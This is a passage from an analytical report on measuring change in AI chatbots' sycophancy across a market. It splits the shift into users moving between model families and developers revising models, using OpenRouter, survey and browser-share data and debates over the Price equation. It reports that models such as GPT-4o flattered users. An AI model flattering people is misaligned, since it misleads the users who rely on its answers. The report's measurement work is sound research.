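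That trend counts every model equally, so average sycophancy weighted by usage could still have risen or fallen. Researchers could combine the scores with usage shares in a trial calculation for API use. The scores are less suitable for consumer products, because a shared system prompt replaces each product's own prompt and only one data point comes from ChatGPT itself. In 24.4% of cases, the grader found no points on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann scored these cases as neutral, which makes models look more alike if they often avoid taking a position.

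Klem and Peters have better scores for consumer products, but they tested only one version from each of four companies, in a single period. They released their software for testing websites, so another team could run the same prompts after the companies replace those versions. Martorell and colleagues' refusal scores in *PowerBench* also come from only one date. Kaplan reviews studies of how deployed models change and notes that none states how small a change it could detect.

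### Tokens, conversations, users or spending

The choice of weight determines whose experience the average describes.

| Weight | What the average describes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models process | Long automated jobs dominate |
| Conversations | Separate sessions | A single question counts as much as a long discussion |
| Users | People | An occasional user counts as much as a heavy one |
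| Spending | Money paid to providers | Free users don't count, and price changes look like changes in use |

Suppose a chatbot family scores 20 for sycophancy and a coding family scores 5. Over a year, the coding family's share of users falls from 10% to 8%, but its remaining users run much longer jobs, so its share of tokens rises from 50% to 75%. The sorting term is 0.02 × (20 − 5) = +0.3 when weighted by users and −0.25 × (20 − 5) = −3.75 when weighted by tokens. Both results are correct, because users shifted toward the more sycophantic family while tokens shifted away from it.

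The best weight for a study depends on what its score counts. If the score is the percentage of replies that are sycophantic, replies are the natural weight, and conversations are a reasonable substitute if their lengths are similar across models. Tokens are a poor substitute because a coding job can produce thousands of tokens that nobody reads. If the question is how many people regularly receive flattery, users are the better weight.

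If the analyst calculates shares by counting users, someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would count toward both, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. The analyst can correct this by dividing that person's weight between the two according to how much they use each.

### When people ask for different things

A model's average behavior can change although neither its weights nor its settings do. Suppose a model scores 2 on coding requests and 20 on requests for personal advice. Coding rises from 40% to 60% of its use:

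- before: (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 20) = 12.8
- after: (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 20) = 9.2

An analyst who scored samples of real conversations but had no record of the tasks would see a fall of 3.6 points and attribute it to model revision. Sycophancy does vary by topic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports average rates across 17 models of 39% for education, 32% for relationships and the workplace, 13% for health and 7% for the environment.

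To separate the effect, let *q* be the share of a family's use that goes to a type of task and *s* the family's score on that type. The family's overall score *z* is then Σ*qs*, and the change in the mean has three parts:

Δ*z̄* = Σ(Δ*w* × *z*) + Σ(*w*′ × Σ(Δ*q* × *s*)) + Σ(*w*′ × Σ(*q*′ × Δ*s*))

The outer sums run over families and the inner sums over types of task. From left to right, the parts measure movement between families, changes in task mix, and changes in how families handle the same tasks. In the following example, Family A is the unchanged model above, and Family B is a second family whose developer revises how it gives advice.

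| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all use | 60% → 50% | 40% → 50% |
| Coding's share of the family's use | 40% → 60% | 50% → 50% |
| Score on coding | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Score on advice | 20 → 20 | 10 → 6 |
| Overall score | 12.8 → 9.2 | 6 → 4 |

The usage-weighted mean falls by 3.48 points, from 10.08 to 6.60:

- movement between families: (−0.1 × 12.8) + (0.1 × 6) = −0.68
- task mix: 0.5 × (9.2 − 12.8) = −1.80
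- revision: 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1.00

A two-part split would give −2.80 for within-lineage change, nearly two-thirds of which came from people asking for different things. The order of calculation affects the size of these parts, as it did for the cross term, so a study should check how much they change under other orders.

A fixed test removes the task mix from the calculation. If half the test prompts were about coding and half about advice, Family A would score 11 at both dates and Family B would fall from 6 to 4. The revision would still contribute −1.00, but the mean would fall by only 1.5 points. This is the right method for checking whether developers changed their models, although it misses more than half of the change in the replies people received. Measuring that change requires separate scores for each type of task and records of how often people ask for each. For consumer chatbots,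 usually only the providers have those records, because producing them requires classifying the conversations.

### Errors and intervals

An error in a family's starting score affects both terms, because the sorting term uses that score and the within-lineage term subtracts it from the ending score. If the starting score is too high by *e*, the sorting term changes by Δ*w* × *e* and the within-lineage term by −*w*′ × *e*.

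In the three-family example, Family A's share fell from 0.5 to 0.3. If A's starting score were measured as 22 instead of the true 20, sorting would be −2.9 instead of −2.5, and within-lineage change would be −3.1 instead of −2.5. The same two-point error in the starting score of Family C, whose share grew from 0.2 to 0.3, would raise sorting to −2.3 and lower within-lineage change to −3.1. An error in an ending score affects only the within-lineage term.

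Some error is unavoidable because models give different replies to the same question. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed between the March and June versions on 27% of questions. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the difference between versions was not random. Kaplan calls comparing a model with itself a *null test*, and an AI study should include one for every version.

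Resampling the test questions gives an interval for each term:

1. Draw questions at random from the test until the new set is as large as the original, allowing repeats. Keep all the paraphrases of a question together, because their answers aren't independent.
2. Recalculate every version's score at both dates with this set of questions.
3. Recalculate the sorting and within-lineage terms.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each term.

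Suppose each of the six scores in the three-family example came from 500 questions, with one reply to each, and the errors in the scores were independent. The 95% interval would run from about −3.3 to −1.7 for sorting and from −4.7 to −0.3 for within-lineage change. The interval for within-lineage change is much wider because, for each family, that term multiplies the difference between two uncertain scores by the family's whole ending share. Sorting multiplies only one score by the change in share, which is usually smaller. Asking every version the same questions should narrow both intervals, since a question that draws flattery from every model shifts all the scores together, and that shift mostly cancels out.

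A test needs many questions to detect a small change from a revision. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model whose answers varied little, but only changes of at least 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. A test of that size might detect Family A's 8-point revision but would miss the 1-point revisions of Families B and C. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

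Resampling the questions doesn't account for errors in the usage shares. If the ending shares of Family A and Family B were really 35% each, instead of 30% and 40%, sorting would be −2.0 and within-lineage change −2.85. When sources give different shares for the same models, the analyst can repeat the calculation with each set and report the range.

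## What can published usage data show so far?

Published data show roughly how much usage shifts between developers, but the amount depends heavily on the market. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, the closed models of four US developers lost 39 percentage points of token share in six months. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell 15 percentage points in eleven months. In a survey of companies that build with AI models, six times as many teams upgraded within their existing provider as switched providers.

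These sources measure different things, and few include behavior scores, but they can still set an upper limit on the size of the sorting term.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. Each record gives the time of a request, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens, but not the text. Researchers can use these records to calculate each version's weekly share of usage, but they can't score how the versions behaved without the text.

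Open models grew to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open models was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some later weeks, but averaged 13% over the year. The difference between the lowest and highest weeks is almost 29 points, so the measured shift depends heavily on which weeks are compared.

Part of that growth came from new entrants rather than from users moving between existing models. The Chinese developer MiniMax, for example, went from no traffic to a substantial amount within a quarter. Turnover among open models was also high. Two DeepSeek models processed over half of all open-model tokens early in the period, but by the end no single model had more than 25%.

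*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), gives more recent figures. It tracks the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four developers (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
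| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Usage of the four developers' closed models nearly tripled between January and July 2026, but their share fell by 39 points because usage of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. This would appear as a large shift in the sorting term, although the figures give no evidence that any existing users left.

The 23% is less reliable than it looks, because Taboga's only source note is "Estimates based on OpenRouter data" and he doesn't explain how he made the estimates. The other 77% includes closed models from other companies and open models that the four developers released themselves, so it isn't the share for Chinese models, or even for open models.

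Other researchers could check the estimate, because OpenRouter's website has shown daily token counts for each model since January 2025. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected these counts up to April 11 of that year, along with weekly figures for the apps that send the most traffic. In the week before April 11, two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, together used about 546 billion tokens. OpenRouter was processing over 250 billion tokens a day by then, so the two apps accounted for roughly 30% of its traffic. If either app had changed its default model, each model's share of OpenRouter's total traffic could have changed.

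Token counts also measure input more than output. Aubakirova and colleagues report that by late 2025, the average request contained over 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 tokens of reply. More than 90% of the tokens were therefore input, such as code and documents, which makes weighting by tokens an even poorer substitute for weighting by replies.

### Different developers, different tasks

OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies to find out what people used the models for. The sample came from users who had agreed to this in return for lower prices, and the classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year, although consistent labels only began in May.

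The developers' traffic differed sharply:

| Developer | Main uses on OpenRouter in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, together over 80% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |
| Qwen | Programming, 40% to 60% |
| OpenAI | Science, over half early in the year and under 15% late in the year; programming and technology, 29% each by then |
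| Google | A broad mix, with programming down to about 18% |

OpenAI's row shows how much a developer's task mix can change within a year, which can alter the average behavior of its models even if none are revised. But the task labels are rough. Four-fifths of "science" tokens concerned machine learning and AI, so little of that category is physics or biology.

Movement between developers also varied by task. In May 2025, closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens, non-Chinese open models 22%, and Chinese open models 8%. By late 2025, closed models had fallen to 42% and non-Chinese open models had risen to 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open models. Closed models kept a clear majority of programming tokens throughout.

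People might be especially exposed to flattery in roleplay, so these figures need the same two-level split as the companion and coding markets in the earlier example.

### Do new models replace old ones or rivals?

A new model's usage can come from its predecessor, from a rival, or from new demand. Fradkin compared daily usage before and after three releases in early 2025.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as usage of the new model rose, while DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. If model families are the units, almost all of this change happened within one lineage. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost usage as it grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious loss elsewhere, though at first developers could only use a free, rate-limited version.

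Fradkin concludes that the two Gemini models expanded the market. Their growth still counts as sorting, because slower-growing model families lose share even though their usage doesn't fall. This shift in share changes the average reply, although users of those families get the same replies as before.

The case studies can't rule out other causes. Fradkin has to assume that nothing else of similar importance happened around each release, and that the release didn't draw people to OpenRouter. The second assumption is doubtful because total traffic grew about fivefold in three months. Some of the apparently new demand for Gemini could have come from people who had previously used another company's models directly.

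Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first used a model and checked how many returned in later months. About 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using that model in the fifth month. Later groups returned much less often. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that the early users had found the first model that could do their work, and that they stayed because switching was hard.

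Those percentages are for individual models rather than model families, so a user who went from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet would count as lost. The fifth month for the May group was October, just after Claude 4.5 Sonnet had begun to gain share rapidly, so some of the 60% counted as lost may only have upgraded. The number of users who stayed with Anthropic, which the same records could provide, would be more useful for estimating a sorting term.

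*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and found frequent turnover among both the leading models and the companies that create them. A later version includes a measurement close to the one proposed here. The newsletter asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes that version as finding that the token-weighted median "intelligence score" of models in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

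This figure is a usage-weighted change in capability rather than behavior, and it doesn't separate upgrades from movement between developers. It is also a median, and the Price equation applies to means, so an analyst would need either the mean or Frank and Godsoe's extension of the equation to other statistics.

### Switching and upgrading in companies

The best-known figures on switching come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed over 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, July 31, 2025). The firm reports that 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider in the past year, 23% hadn't changed models, and 11% had switched provider.

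Some upgrades were very fast. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%. If each model family is counted as one unit, most of the switching between models that these teams reported happened within families.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, which the report names as the new market leader. The sample is also small. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of companies, the 95% interval around 11% would run from roughly 6% to 16%.

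Comparing the 11% with the 66% would wrongly suggest that about a seventh of the change in behavior came from sorting, as the market shares in Menlo's own surveys show. The mid-2025 shares below are from National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, which carries Menlo's press release. The others are from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), a review of evidence on companies that use several AI providers. The last row is the remainder.

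| Provider | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 23% | 12% |

Anthropic's share was 24% in 2024, so it gained 16 points in about a year. If all companies had spent the same amount, and all of the 11% that switched had gone to Anthropic, its share would have risen by at most 11 points. The periods don't match exactly, and Menlo surveyed about 500 people in late 2025 instead of 150, which could account for some of the difference. But shares can also move without a switch, when a company adds a second provider and keeps the first, existing customers spend more, or new customers arrive. Costa reports that company spending on generative AI rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $37 billion in 2025, so most of the spending in 2025 was new.

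Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo report in which OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 34%, partly because some companies switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 11% and the 66% also don't measure how much behavior changed each time. An upgrade might hardly affect sycophancy while a switch changes it a lot, or the reverse. A decomposition needs the size of each change as well as the number of teams that made one.

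Many companies now use more than one provider. Costa cites a January 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which 81% of 100 executives at very large companies reported having three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68% the year before. He argues that this is permanent because each provider's models are best at different tasks. Demirer and colleagues also found more firms using several models, but most of these firms concentrated their usage on one, which looks more like experimentation. The two findings are compatible because a model "in testing" may process very few tokens, so records of actual use are better evidence of usage shares.

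Costa points out that a16z invests in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic, and that where their surveys disagree, each tends to favor the company its publisher has invested in. Aubakirova, the lead author of the OpenRouter study, works at a16z.

### Cards, downloads and companies' own reports

Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Costa describes an index of more than 70,000 US businesses from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. The index includes AI subscriptions that employees buy without telling their IT department. Costa cites a company that found $120,000 a year of such spending that appeared on no provider's dashboard. Card data can track which AI companies businesses pay, but it can't identify which model answered. It also leaves out free use and may record access bought through a cloud service as a payment to the cloud company.

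Measuring usage by spending also gives much more weight to expensive models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together took 88% of company spending in late 2025, while Taboga puts the closed models of those three and xAI at 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in July 2026. Price explains part of this gap. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar capability. If the other 77% of tokens all cost a tenth as much, the 23% would account for three-quarters of the spending. Two analysts could therefore disagree about which companies dominate the same traffic if one measured spending and the other counted tokens.

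Download counts from Hugging Face have the opposite bias. They cover open models that people run on their own machines, which OpenRouter doesn't record, and they omit closed models. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small open models lost share on OpenRouter but may have grown overall, because people most often run these models themselves. Download counts also don't measure how much people use a model after downloading it.

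AI companies also publish studies of their own traffic, such as OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* and Anthropic's reports on the use of Claude. These studies can describe the tasks people bring to one company's products, but they can't measure movement between companies, because a user who leaves disappears from the data. Combining several companies' reports would require all of them to count the same thing over the same period.

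Surveys of individuals fill part of this gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of chatbot users recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the platforms they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months, and the average was 2.83. Among Claude's users, 31.1% (14 of 45) had switched to it from another main chatbot, compared with 8.6% of ChatGPT's (12 of 139). Eleven of the 14 who switched to Claude came from ChatGPT.

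These people are more engaged than most users, and nearly four-fifths used chatbots daily or almost daily, so the figures probably overstate switching in the general population. The widespread use of several chatbots still matters for measurement, because someone who asks ChatGPT three questions a day and Gemini one can reverse those numbers without reporting a switch.

### Why OpenRouter probably overstates sorting elsewhere

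OpenRouter is the richest public source of usage shares, but its users can change models more easily than almost anyone else. It offers hundreds of models through one interface, so developers can often move to another company's model by changing the model name in their code. The service can also fall back to another model when the preferred one is unavailable. People who value this flexibility are also the most likely to sign up.

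Elsewhere, switching takes more work. Taboga lists what a customer would have to rebuild or give up, including conversation history, connections to other software, security permissions, and tests built around one model's behavior. Besanson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Inference Bottleneck*, using an economic model of AI markets. He expects services that route requests to make switching easier, while products built around one model's features stay tied to its provider.

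For users of consumer chatbots, the most common change requires no decision. According to a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025*, OpenAI's strategy that year was to deliver new models and features through the existing ChatGPT interface. On OpenRouter, however, users usually have to select a new version themselves, so even switching between models in the same family is mostly a choice.

Free offers also contribute to shifts in usage. xAI gave away access to its models for a time, so Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of programming traffic. They also link free distribution through consumer apps to a sudden increase in the range of tasks people gave xAI's models.

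Switching can also be easy outside OpenRouter. Awan and colleagues argue that consumers face almost no switching costs, since another chatbot is only a browser tab away. Large customers can move too, and Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The four US developers' share on OpenRouter barely changed during 2025, so easy switching doesn't produce a large shift every year. But it makes one possible on short notice, as in the first half of 2026, so an estimate from OpenRouter shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT's users or to companies with their own contracts.

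### An upper limit on the sorting term

Shares alone can't give a sorting term, but they can limit it. Consider only families that are in use throughout a period, with shares that add up to 100% at both dates. Every point of share that one family loses must then go to another. Call the total the *moved share*, *M*:

*M* = ½ Σ|Δ*w*|

The vertical bars make losses count as positive numbers. The sum counts each moved point twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so the formula halves it.

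The sorting term is Σ(Δ*w* × *z*). Grouping the families that gained share and the families that lost it gives

sorting = *M* × (average starting score of the gainers − average starting score of the losers)

Each average weights a family by the amount of share it gained or lost. Neither average can be higher than the highest score in the market or lower than the lowest, so

|sorting| ≤ *M* × (highest starting score − lowest starting score)

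In the three-family example, Family A lost 0.2 of usage and Families B and C gained 0.1 each, so *M* is 0.2. The starting scores were 20, 10 and 5, so the limit is 0.2 × (20 − 5) = 3.0. The actual sorting term was −2.5, which is smaller in size than the limit because half of the usage that moved went to Family B instead of Family C. Sorting reaches the limit only if all the losses come from the highest-scoring families and all the gains go to the lowest-scoring ones.

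The same argument works for the economists' formulas if the analyst uses the scores that match each formula. The formula of Baily and colleagues uses the ending scores of 12, 9 and 6, which give a limit of 1.2, and the actual term was −0.9. Averaged scores give a limit of 2.1, and the actual term was −1.7.

The limit fails if the data combine model families. Suppose a source reported A and B as a single group, whose share fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The moved share would appear to be 0.1, and multiplying it by the full range of scores would give 1.5, well below the true 2.5, because the data would not show the 0.1 that moved from A to B. A limit based on developers' shares therefore applies only to movement between developers, not to movement between one developer's model families.

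The table below shows the moved shares that the published figures imply. The last column assumes that the highest and lowest scores in the market are 10 percentage points apart.

| Usage measure | Period | Groups | Moved share | Limit on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits | October 2025 to September 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, all others | 18.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Company spending | 2023 to late 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, all others | 42 points | 4.2 points |
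| Roleplay tokens on OpenRouter | May to late 2025 | Closed, Chinese open, other open | 28 points | 2.8 points |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | January 2025 to January 2026 | Closed models of four US developers, all others | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | January to July 2026 | Same as above | 38.8 points | 3.9 points |

The browser figures are the Similarweb estimates given at the beginning of this report. ChatGPT lost 15.4 points and the smaller assistants together lost 3.3, while Gemini gained 11.4 and Claude gained 7.3.

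Lumping models into two groups hides shifts within each group. In the table's row for January 2025 to January 2026, only 2.6 points moved between the groups, yet within about the same period Chinese open models rose from almost nothing to nearly 30% of tokens in some weeks. Much of their gain must have come from models other than the four US developers' closed ones. The table also has an error that overstates shifts, because it counts usage of new companies' models as a gain by an existing group. A proper calculation would report that usage as entry.

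### Two trial calculations

The following results are illustrations, not estimates. They use published figures that nobody collected for this purpose.

Usage-weighted figures already exist for one trait, the "intelligence score" on OpenRouter, whose median rose by 0.14 during 2025. The four US developers' closed models had a combined share of tokens that changed by only 0.026 between the start and end of that year. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean rose as much as the median, movement between these models and all others could explain at most 0.026 of the 0.14 rise, or less than a fifth. The rest would have to come from newer versions, new companies, or movement within the two groups, such as from OpenAI to Anthropic or from Llama to DeepSeek.

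This limit depends heavily on treating the median as a mean. A median can jump when a small amount of usage crosses the middle of the distribution, so the true limit could be higher. Still, a researcher with the scores and OpenRouter's weekly token counts could already do the full calculation for capability.

No complete set of sycophancy scores is available to match the browser shares. OpenAI's scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main cover only its own models. They are still enough to set a limit on the effect of usage shifts, because most of the share that moved came from ChatGPT.

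OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and the shift in browser visits took place later, between October 2025 and September 2026, so the calculation can follow that order.

1. *Revision.* If ChatGPT had 71.8% of usage in August, as it did in October, replacing GPT-4o lowered the market's mean by 0.718 × 0.093 = 0.067.
2. *Users leaving ChatGPT.* ChatGPT lost 0.154 of usage at a score of 0.052. If all of it had gone to assistants that never flattered anyone, the mean would have fallen by 0.154 × 0.052 = 0.008.
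3. *Users leaving smaller assistants.* These lost 0.033 of usage. If they had been as sycophantic as GPT-4o, the mean would have fallen by another 0.005. If they had flattered users every time, with a score of 1, it would have fallen by 0.033.

Shifts in usage could therefore have lowered the mean by about 0.013 under the milder assumption and by 0.041 in the most extreme case. Both are smaller than the 0.067 drop from the single revision. OpenAI had already replaced its most sycophantic default by the time people left ChatGPT, so their leaving could no longer lower the mean by much.

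Applying Price's formula in one step, with GPT-4o's score at the start and gpt-5-main's at the end, would assign up to 0.022 to users leaving ChatGPT and 0.052 to the revision. The total is the same as when the steps are calculated separately, but the sorting part is almost three times as large because the one-step calculation treats those users as leaving GPT-4o.

If Gemini and Claude were more sycophantic than ChatGPT, their gains in usage would instead have raised average sycophancy. To fully cancel out the effect of the revision, they would need to average at least 0.40 on OpenAI's test, nearly three times GPT-4o's score. That seems unlikely, but only a test of all three assistants with the same prompts could rule it out.

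The result rests on these assumptions:

- **Browser visits represent replies.** They leave out mobile apps, where ChatGPT appears to have a larger share. Including apps would probably make the revision count for more.
- **Every ChatGPT reply changed from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main.** Some users already had reasoning models, and some paying users went back to GPT-4o. If the change affected only half of the replies, the revision would contribute 0.033. That is still more than the 0.013 but less than the extreme 0.041.
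- **The test reflects behavior in the app.** OpenAI ran it on a fixed set of messages, and its scores have to lie between 0 and 1 for the limits to hold.
- **ChatGPT still scored 0.052 in October.** A higher score at that point would make departures from ChatGPT matter more.
- **The smaller assistants act as one lineage.** Movement among them is invisible, and so is the entry of new ones.
- **Other revisions don't count.** The calculation leaves out changes to Gemini, Claude and later versions of GPT-5, so it compares one revision with a year of shifts in usage and doesn't divide up the total change.

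The comparison also can't be applied to other markets. Shifts in browser visits could match a revision worth 0.067 only if the most and least sycophantic assistants were at least 0.36 apart on this test. On OpenRouter, where 38.8 points of share moved in the first half of 2026, a gap of 0.17 could be enough. A single round of testing on the models in use in January 2026 could have shown whether the closed US models and the ones that overtook them differ by that much.

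## Does a large sorting term show that users select for the trait?

Suppose researchers had tested the models on OpenRouter in January 2026 and found that the ones that later overtook the closed US models were much less sycophantic. The sorting term for the next six months would have been large, but it wouldn't show that anyone had switched models because of sycophancy. The term depends only on usage shares and sycophancy scores, so it would be the same whatever users' reasons were.

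Price is an obvious rival explanation in this case, since open models are usually much cheaper than closed ones of similar capability. In other cases, a model may gain users because it is the default assistant on a phone, comes with an office-software subscription that people already pay for, or writes better code. Another may grow more slowly because its provider runs short of computing capacity and has to turn customers away. If any of these factors is correlated with sycophancy, growth will be too, even if nobody notices flattery.

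### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* objects from selection *for* properties. His example was a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom. The green balls are selected, but they are selected *for* their small size, because color doesn't affect whether a ball falls through.

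Here is a version of the toy with two model families, over three months:

| Family | Price per million tokens | Sycophancy score | Share of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1 | 20 | 40% → 60% |
| Expensive | $5 | 10 | 60% → 40% |

If 20% of users move from an expensive model family that scores 10 for flattery to a cheap one that scores 20, the sorting term is (0.2 × 20) − (0.2 × 10) = +2.0. Suppose they all moved to save money and would have done so even if the cheap family had scored 10. This is selection for low price, which results in selection of the more flattering family. The sorting term is still correct, because the average reply users receive has become more flattering by 2 points. But it would mislead the developer of the expensive family, who might start flattering people to win them back when only a price cut would work.

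Economists ran into the same problem when they studied which producers survive. Earlier studies had linked survival to productivity measured by revenue. On that measure, a plant can look productive because it makes a lot from its inputs or because it charges high prices. Say two plants use identical inputs. Plant X makes 120 units and sells them at $0.90 each, for $108, while Plant Y makes 100 units and sells them at $1.10 each, for $110. Y looks more productive, although X makes a fifth more. If X closes and Y survives, the market has selected for whatever lets Y charge more, but measured by revenue, it seems to have selected for productivity.

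In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Price was negatively correlated with physical productivity and positively correlated with revenue productivity. Efficiency and demand both affected survival, but their effects offset each other in the revenue measure, so earlier work had underestimated both. These markets selected for something closer to profitability, and physical efficiency is only one source of that.

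A study of AI would repeat the mistake if it scored models by users' ratings, because a reply can earn a high rating by being correct or by being flattering. If the most accurate models tended to flatter less, the two effects would partly cancel, and the study would underestimate how much users respond to accuracy and to flattery.

### Van Veelen and Frank on the Price equation

Biologists often call the covariance term "selection", but they have disagreed for years about whether they should. Matthijs van Veelen, quoted earlier, argues in detail against reading the equation as a statistical result.

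His objection is easiest to see in the equation's regression form, where the covariance is a slope multiplied by the variance of the scores. In the three-family example, the families scored 20, 10 and 5, and their fitness, or growth relative to the average, was 0.6, 1.33 and 1.5. The sorting term was −2.5 and the variance of the scores is 39, so the slope is −2.5 ÷ 39 = −0.064. This means that fitness was on average 0.064 lower for each extra point of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that sycophancy caused the difference.

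Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, a different paper from Frank and Godsoe's of the same name, shows that this slope belongs to one particular statistical model, in which every point has the same effect. Other models give other equations, all of them equally exact. A quadratic model, for example, lets the effect of a point grow or shrink as sycophancy rises. For the three families, the two models give these results:

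| Model | Sorting term | Effect of one more point at a score of 5 | Effect of one more point at a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −2.5 | −0.064 | −0.064 |
| Quadratic curve | −2.5 | −0.020 | −0.100 |

The terms in each equation add up to the observed change, so that match isn't evidence for either slope. The analyst has to choose between the models by ordinary statistical standards, and three families are too few for that because a quadratic curve can pass exactly through all three points.

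Complete usage records for five assistants would show exactly how much each one grew, but five cases are too few to show how sycophancy affects growth. Van Veelen gives the example of a population of two, in which one individual carries a gene and has two offspring, while the other lacks it and has none. The slope is 2. We know everything about this population, but it is far too small to show that the gene adds two offspring. He compares it to a genetic disorder so rare that only a handful of people in the UK were born with it over several years. A doctor could know what happened to every one of them and still be unable to give a new patient reliable odds.

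Van Veelen believes that biologists have done real damage by overlooking this. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, he observes that they borrow terms such as "regression coefficient" from statistics without worrying about the choice of model or statistical significance. He and his co-authors give an example in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012). A biologist had used the Price equation to argue that any model of selection among groups can be restated in terms of effects on relatives, but van Veelen and his co-authors found a simple model for which this fails. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argues that the equation is so general that its terms are meaningless unless the analyst adds restrictive assumptions.

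Frank starts his defense from a point van Veelen accepts, that the equation holds for any data. In 2012, Frank called the covariance term the part of the change caused by selection, and by selection he meant only that members of the earlier population contributed unequally to the later one. He found it hard to think of a way to divide the change that would describe selection better at this level of generality. The term doesn't depend on any law connecting sycophancy to growth, so choosing the wrong law can't make it wrong. In the table above, it is −2.5 in both rows. In *Price's equation made clear*, Andy Gardner also defines selection as the covariance and argues that people who call the equation useless misunderstand how biologists use it.

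Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, describes the split as pure algebra, which becomes causal only when an analyst treats the coefficients as effects and decides what to hold fixed in a what-if comparison. Economists use the same algebra in the *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, which splits a pay gap between two groups into a part due to differences in, say, education and a part due to unequal pay for the same education. People who study discrimination usually care most about the second part. The geneticist Ronald Fisher, who used this algebra decades earlier, cared about the first, the change in the make-up of the population. The analyst has to choose which question to ask, because the algebra is the same either way.

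These positions are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests. Frank's argument justifies using the sorting term to describe what happened, and van Veelen's shows that a slope calculated from that term can't be treated as the effect of sycophancy. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "selection" means.

### When the terms have a causal reading

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (2020), the philosophers Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka work out what would have to be true for the equation's terms to measure causes. They compare the equation to sorting the money in a purse into coins and bills. Anyone with the purse can do that, but it doesn't show where the money came from. To measure how much a cause contributed, the analyst has to determine what would have happened without it.

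In the three-family example, the mean fell by 5 points, from 14 to 9. Removing one cause at a time gives these results:

- **No revision.** If usage had moved as it did but every family had kept its starting score, the mean would have fallen to 11.5. Revision therefore made a difference of −2.5.
- **No shifts in usage.** If every family had changed its score as it did but kept its starting share, the mean would have fallen to 9.9. Shifts in usage therefore made a difference of −0.9.

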